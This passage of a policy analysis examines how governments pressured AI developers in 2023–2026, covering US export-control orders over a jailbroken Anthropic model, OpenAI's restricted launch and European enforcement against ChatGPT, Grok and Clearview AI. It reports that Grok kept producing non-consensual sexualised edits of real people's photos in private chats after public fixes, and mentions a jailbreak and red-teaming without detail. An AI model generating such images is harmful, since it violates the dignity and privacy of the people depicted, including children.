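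OpenAI and the White House described the government's role differently. OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). A White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and pointed to the executive order's ban on compulsory approval, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

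### Whether OpenAI was responding to a threat

No official is on record as threatening OpenAI. The closest thing to a threat comes from a source cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, who said Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. If a threat influenced OpenAI, it was probably the example of Anthropic, which would make this a case of general deterrence.

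The timing supports that reading. OpenAI had just seen officials take a competitor's best model away from all its customers. An administration official had also told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the government. On 13 June, before the request to OpenAI, a person familiar with the events predicted, "Companies will not screw with the White House."

OpenAI also accepted more restrictions than it had planned for. It had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve customers one by one or that only about 20 companies would get the model at first. Waiting also put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Fable was back on sale from 1 July, so for eight days Anthropic could sell its best model to everyone while OpenAI could not.

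But OpenAI was cooperating before Anthropic's troubles began. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman held meetings at the White House in early June. The executive order had made such a review likely, though not compulsory. A company that wanted to influence the design of the review had good reason to help officials with an early case.

Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human attempts to break the model's safeguards before the full launch. The preview lasted almost exactly that long, so the government's request may have added little delay, although it did reduce the number of customers who could use the model in the meantime.

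OpenAI said it complied because it believed a limited launch was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That statement is consistent with OpenAI expecting either goodwill in return for patience or an export-control letter if it went ahead. Neither side had much reason to mention a threat, because the White House had promised not to require licences and OpenAI still needed the officials' support. OpenAI didn't respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked why it had complied.

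Suppose there was a 60% chance that OpenAI would have agreed to the request without the order to Anthropic, and that the order raised this to 95%. Given that OpenAI did agree, the chance that the order made the difference is (95 − 60)/95, or about 37%. The 60% is a guess, and a starting figure of 20% would give about 79%. OpenAI had already cooperated for a month, which supports the higher starting figure, so the order probably did more to make the limits severe than to make OpenAI willing to accept limits at all.

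The request to OpenAI was also easier to enforce because it came before the release, whereas Anthropic had to take a model away from existing customers.

By September, the review looked routine. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that officials had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Altman said the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." He also said working closely with government safety institutes would become more important as models improved. Companies could keep taking part because they remember what happened in June or because they find the reviews useful, and his remark doesn't make clear which.

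### The Defense Department's opposite demand

Earlier in 2026, the government had threatened Anthropic to try to make it loosen its restrictions. The company did not allow the military to use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, but the company refused.

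In March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage or spy on military systems. The designation put at risk the company's business with defence contractors and its contract with the department, worth up to $200 million. The government could carry out the threat partly because other AI companies were willing to take the work.

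Anthropic sued, and two courts ruled differently. In late March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation after finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly about the dispute. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic, which had kept its limits, therefore remained shut out of Defense Department contracts but could still work with other agencies.

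| | Defense Department demand | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | Fewer limits on military use | No access for foreign nationals | A launch to approved partners only |
| Penalty | Exclusion from defence work | Criminal and civil penalties | None announced |
| Company's response | Refused and sued | Complied the same day, under protest | Complied, under protest |

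Anthropic's revenue was already in the billions, so it could survive without the military contract. Conceding might have hurt it more than losing the contract, because it had publicly defended those limits and many of its staff and customers cared about them. In June, it faced possible prosecution and could obey the order without giving up any principle it had defended. Anthropic has long argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

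White House officials say the two disputes were unrelated. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the administration's adviser on AI, says the same. Even if they are right, Anthropic could reasonably have wondered in June whether officials would find another reason to punish it after it fixed the jailbreak, and that doubt makes compliance less attractive.

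A credible threat is equally useful to an official who wants a dangerous model withdrawn and to one who wants a safeguard removed. If developers learn from June that resisting Washington does them too much harm, the next defence secretary may find it easier to persuade them to remove safeguards. A published safety standard would limit this danger, because officials could then punish a company only for falling short of the standard, not for keeping extra restrictions.

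### Threats without a published standard

Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, told Roytburg and Nolan that the country had acquired an informal licensing system with no consistent rules. Spencer Fane points out that the letter lifting the controls on Anthropic contains no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The letter also binds only that company, so other developers can't use it to learn what officials expect of them.

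Anthropic objected mainly to the standard that the order seemed to apply. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that probably no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak is enough to justify a withdrawal, every developer is always in breach, and better safeguards only somewhat reduce the chance of being caught. Developers might also become reluctant to let outsiders test their models, because Amazon's researchers found a weakness that Anthropic could have fixed and the result was an 18-day shutdown.

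Officials also seemed to treat similar models differently. On 22 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released an updated cybersecurity model, and officials didn't visibly object. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Similar scores on one test don't show that the two models are equally dangerous, and OpenAI may have had tighter control over who could use its model. But the government didn't explain the difference in treatment, so other companies could conclude that good relations with officials mattered more than good safeguards. A source familiar with the administration's thinking encouraged that conclusion by telling Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix".

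The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it, without a public rule. An export-control expert cited in Dawn said Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies that the department had never used. Other specialists doubted that export law covers a model people use remotely, since the model itself never leaves the country. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to explain his legal authority, technical evidence and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

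The threat to reimpose the order remains usable partly because nobody has tested it in court. A ruling against the order would have removed much of the threat's force. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, perhaps because a lawsuit would have taken longer than 18 days. The company had also just filed for a stock-market listing, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the government could have interfered with the listing.

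### The security case for acting quickly

The officials had serious reasons for hurrying. Fable was already available to the public, and Amazon, which had money at stake in Anthropic's success, had warned about it. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia could use the models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos.

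If they were right, a normal procedure would have been too slow. An attacker with a jailbroken model could do a lot of harm in the 21 days that the EU allows for a reply before a fine, and winning the case later wouldn't undo the theft of a password or repair a hospital's computers. Some secrecy is defensible too, since publishing the exact tests would show hostile governments what the NSA worries about.

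Speed doesn't explain everything officials left out, though. They could have shown Anthropic their evidence that afternoon. Amodei's team claimed that day that older public models found the same flaws, and officials could have checked this too. Anthropic later backed the claim with tests. If it was true, leaving Fable available for another night would have added little to what attackers could already do.

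An emergency power with a short time limit would meet most of the objections on both sides. For example, officials could suspend a model immediately but have to give the developer their evidence within two days, and the suspension would end after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Anthropic might well accept something like this, because in its 12 June statement it supported a power to block unsafe releases under a statute with clear and fair procedures. The threat of suspension would also be more credible, since developers would have less hope of overturning a suspension in court.

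Congress would have to pass such a law, and the administration has instead moved towards keeping its rules private. It had a framework for reviewing models by September, but Axios reports that it did not plan to publish it. New and foreign companies have to guess at rules that developers already in the review process can learn by asking.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

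The accord is fairly shallow in the sense Downs, Rocke and Barsoom use for treaties, meaning that it requires little beyond what the parties would have done anyway. Large companies already have auditors and board committees for their finances, and Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028 whether or not they signed. The accord could still be useful if it brings those audits forward by a year or covers companies that would have done less. It carries no legal penalty, so a company that signed and then appointed a friendly auditor would mainly risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure.

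Companies have had reason to fear the president's displeasure since June, when officials showed that they could remove a model from the market without a law that mentions AI. Anthropic still operates under Lutnick's written warning. The accord may therefore be backed by a stronger threat than its text suggests, but companies can't tell which failures would provoke a response. They may take more care to please the White House than to do good audits.

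Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". In November, California sued OpenAI, one of the signatories, under state law, so it didn't have to wait for Clayton to decide what the accord required.

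## National regulators and AI products already on the market

Before the European Commission could fine a model developer, national regulators were ordering AI companies to change products already in use, relying mainly on privacy and online-safety laws. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month, X restricted its chatbot Grok but left large gaps, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI denied that European regulators had any authority over it. All three cases are attempts at compellence, since regulators were telling each company to stop or change something it was already doing.

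### Italy restricts ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI told people too little about how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded on 31 March by taking ChatGPT offline in Italy.

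Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) sets out what OpenAI had to do by 30 April for the service to resume. It had to publish a clear notice about its use of data and ask Italian users to confirm their age. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead. It also had to let people object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or erased. The later deadlines were 15 May for a public information campaign and 30 September for a system that could actually verify ages.

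ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline. According to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023), OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave EU users a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. In a statement quoted by ANSA (2023), the Garante said some of the new information was also available to users outside Europe.

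The order very probably caused these changes. They match the Garante's list closely, and OpenAI made them two days before the deadline. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that none of this would have happened voluntarily. (GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, its main privacy law.)

A restriction that ends when the company complies can give it a stronger incentive to comply than a fine. Suppose being offline costs a company 1 unit a day and the required changes have a one-time cost of 20 units. If the company expects to stay offline for more than 20 days otherwise, it saves money by making the changes immediately. A 10% chance of paying a 20-unit fine in three years has an expected cost of only 2 units. The company also knows exactly how to end the restriction.

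But the Garante gave up much of this pressure when it let ChatGPT return. It later accused OpenAI of never carrying out the information campaign, due two weeks after the service returned. No court has ruled on that accusation. If it is right, OpenAI met the demands it had to satisfy to restore service in Italy but neglected one due afterwards.

### The fine and the Irish subsidiary

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI appealed, arguing among other things that the fine was far larger than its Italian revenue at the time, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026). In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the whole amount. A year later it annulled the fine and the campaign order.

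The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, depends on which country's regulator was in charge. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office leads any cross-border case against it. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act against it. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised this as its EU base on 15 February 2024. The Garante, Italy's regulator, had opened its case in January 2024 but did not decide it until November. The court held that it should have passed the case to the Irish regulator in February.

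The Garante argued that the transfer rule covered only continuing breaches, and that the breaches it was punishing had already ended. The court rejected this argument because a regulator would then have to examine the breaches before knowing whether it had jurisdiction. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap during the period when a product launches.

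The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the accusations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). The court also did not find that OpenAI chose Ireland to avoid the Garante, and the company founded its Irish subsidiary before the Italian restriction. Even so, OpenAI escaped the Garante's fine without leaving the Italian market. Companies can use this milder form of exit wherever several regulators enforce the same law.

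GDPR fines are generally an uncertain threat. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. At that rate, the expected penalty for a company facing a possible €15 million fine would be €195,000. The chance of a fine is surely higher for a famous company with a serious breach. The article also cites a campaign group's estimate that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies. Billions of euros were still under appeal, so Ireland may yet collect much more.

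Days before the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed how much the company was at fault or whether the fine was proportionate.

### Grok's sexualised images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the xAI chatbot built into it, would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often posted the results publicly, and some of the people pictured were children. Regulators wanted this to stop, but it is harder to check whether a chatbot has stopped making such images than whether a privacy notice is missing.

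| Date in 2026 | Action by regulators | Action by X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | The UK's online-safety regulator, Ofcom, contacts X | |
| 9 January | | Limits Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | | Announces that Grok's account on X will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, for any user |
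| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | |

Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a service. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission brought its case under the Digital Services Act after sexually explicit images and possible child abuse material appeared on X. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X described its new safeguards to them.

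The first restriction came before any country had blocked Grok, so the blocks can't have caused it, although the threat of one might have. That restriction did little, because people could still pay for the feature or use Grok's separate app. The broader restriction followed two blocks and a formal investigation within five days, but it also followed widespread public anger, including among X's own users, and the effects of these pressures can't be separated. The Commission's investigation came after both restrictions, so it could have influenced them only if X expected it.

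The restrictions worked much better in public than in private. Reuters reporters gave Grok's chatbot photographs of clothed colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often explaining that the person had not consented. The chatbot complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a drop that could be due to chance. Grok's public account, however, had largely stopped posting such images. X had therefore fixed the part that regulators and journalists could see without running their own tests. The reporters worked in the United States and Britain, so their results don't show what Grok did in Indonesia or Malaysia.

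### The EU ban of December 2026

The EU responded to the wider problem by amending the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Breaking the ban carries the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a developer can break the ban in two ways. The first is to offer a system intended for making such images, like a "nudification" app that undresses people in photographs. The second is to offer a general system that foreseeably and repeatably makes them without significant modification and lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this. A general image tool is therefore legal if its safeguards are good enough, and the developer would be wise to keep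 evidence that they are. Terms of use that forbid such images would probably not be enough.

This test addresses Grok's failure in private chats better than a demand to clean up X would, because it applies whether or not anyone publishes the picture. A system that complied with two-thirds of such requests would have trouble passing it. But the ban covers images that show a person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so many of the bikini pictures that caused the outcry may fall outside it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

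On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they had assessed the risks of nudification apps and what they were doing to stop people, including children, from downloading them, The Brussels Times (2026) reports. These requests came under the Digital Services Act and are not accusations. The Commission had already asked Apple and Google about such apps in October 2025, according to The Standard's *EU grills Apple, Snapchat, YouTube over risks to children* (2025). The new requests suggest that the first had not settled the matter, though the Commission may instead have wanted to know how the stores had prepared for the ban.

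It makes sense for European regulators to question app stores about nudification apps, because the developer may be a few people in a country that ignores European fines. Apple and Google have offices, staff and billions of euros in revenue in Europe, and they can remove an app in minutes. Banks play a similar role with the Financial Action Task Force's lists, cutting off customers the organization couldn't reach itself.

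### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police and security agencies. By 2023 its database held more than 30 billion images, according to the company. European regulators objected that it had no right to collect Europeans' faces without their knowledge, and ordered it to stop and to delete the images. Italy, France and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* (2025) puts the total of its European fines at about €100 million.

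The company has no office in the EU. In October 2025, CyberInsider reported that outside Britain it had neither paid the fines nor stopped processing Europeans' data. European regulators can't seize assets that aren't in Europe, and American courts generally won't enforce another country's fines.

In 2022 the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. Clearview contested this in court, and a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. The case then went to the Court of Appeal, which began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). By early December, more than four years after the fine, the court had apparently not published a judgment on whether the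 Commissioner could impose it.

UK privacy law covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview argues that it only supplies images and that its clients, foreign state bodies outside the law's reach, do any monitoring. The Commissioner replies that collecting and organizing the images is itself monitoring, and cites promotional material in which Clearview offered intelligence on "human activities and behavioral trends". The outcome could matter for AI safety rules, because a developer that supplies a model from abroad might make a similar argument about how its customers use it.

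Complying would also cost Clearview far more than it cost OpenAI. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026) reports the company's claim that the deletion order would put it out of business, presumably because it can't reliably tell which of its billions of faces belong to UK residents. The company has an interest in exaggerating, but if the claim is even roughly true, no fine it could afford would persuade it to obey. Its lawyer said 190 of its 236 clients were police, federal investigative or military bodies, and the others were also in law enforcement or national security. These customers are unlikely to leave over a privacy ruling in another country.

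In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. Austria treats some privacy violations as crimes, so the managers could face prison and personal liability. That threat doesn't depend on Clearview having European assets, because managers who want to visit Europe would be at risk. The complaint only asks prosecutors to act, although PPC Land's headline refers to criminal charges. No decision by the prosecutors appears to be public yet.

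### Which features went with compliance

| | ChatGPT in Italy | Grok | Clearview AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Inform users, let people object, check ages | Stop making sexualised images of real people | Stop collecting faces and delete those it holds |
| Threat | Staying offline in Italy | Blocks, and large fines in the UK and EU | Fines |
| Response | Made the changes on the list | Restricted the tool in two steps | Disputed regulators' authority |
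| Sanction | Four weeks offline; a €15 million fine, later annulled | Temporary blocks, including in Indonesia and Malaysia | About €100 million in fines, unpaid in the EU |
| Change in the product | New notices, an objection form and an age check | Few public images, but many still available in private | None known |

Three cases chosen because they are well known can't prove what makes companies comply. They differ in too many ways, and cases where a company gave in quietly are less likely to become well known. In June 2024, for example, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after talks with the Irish regulator. It was not fined, and it resumed nearly a year later with better notices and an easier way to object.

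The Garante's cases offer a slightly better comparison, because it applied the same law to OpenAI, Clearview and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In early 2025 it blocked DeepSeek, as it had restricted ChatGPT. But DeepSeek did not make the changes that would have let it return, and the ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. *A fast way to block the product* is therefore not enough. Blocking protects local users, but the company will change the product only if it wants those users back. A block would achieve nothing against Clearview, since its customers are elsewhere.

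Local revenue explains less about a company's compliance than it seems to. OpenAI earned little in Italy in 2023 but complied with the Italian regulator within weeks. It may have been considering future customers, or the rest of Europe, where regulators in Spain, France, Poland and Germany were opening their own investigations. Expected revenue in a region may matter more than current revenue, and regulators can't find it in a company's accounts.

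*Local staff* were not necessary either, since OpenAI's Irish subsidiary was only a week old when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT. But if a company has a local office, a court has someone to summon. In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the High Court in Dublin, where X has its European headquarters, to stop the company from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month.

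The same case and the Garante's list of conditions both support *a clear and limited demand*. X could stop using one kind of data without giving up Grok, and OpenAI could add a form without giving up ChatGPT, but Clearview would have had to destroy much of what it sells. A limited demand also makes it easier for a regulator to tell when to lift the sanction. Indonesia and Malaysia had to rely partly on the company's own description of Grok's safeguards, while tests elsewhere showed that the chatbot was still making the images.

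*Several regulators acting together* had the weakest connection with compliance. Clearview faced more national fines than either of the other companies and ignored them. Because nobody could collect the fines, adding more did not increase the pressure to comply. Joint action helps if it enlarges the market a company could lose, and the investigations that followed Italy's may have had that effect on OpenAI. It can also hinder enforcement, since the Garante lost its fine because of the rule that coordinates Europe's privacy regulators.

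These cases involved privacy and content rules, so the results may not carry over to rules against catastrophic risk. OpenAI could meet most of the Garante's demands with new web pages and forms, whereas a demanding safety standard might delay its best model by months. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon may also go unnoticed until someone uses the model that way, while anyone could see a missing notice or an abusive picture. A national block also does little against harm that crosses borders, such as an epidemic that begins elsewhere.

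A frontier developer with many European customers resembles OpenAI in 2023 more than it resembles Clearview. A small foreign lab that publishes a dangerous model's weights and sells nothing in Europe would be closer to Clearview. European regulators would then have to act through companies they can reach, such as the sites that host the weights and the cloud providers that run them.
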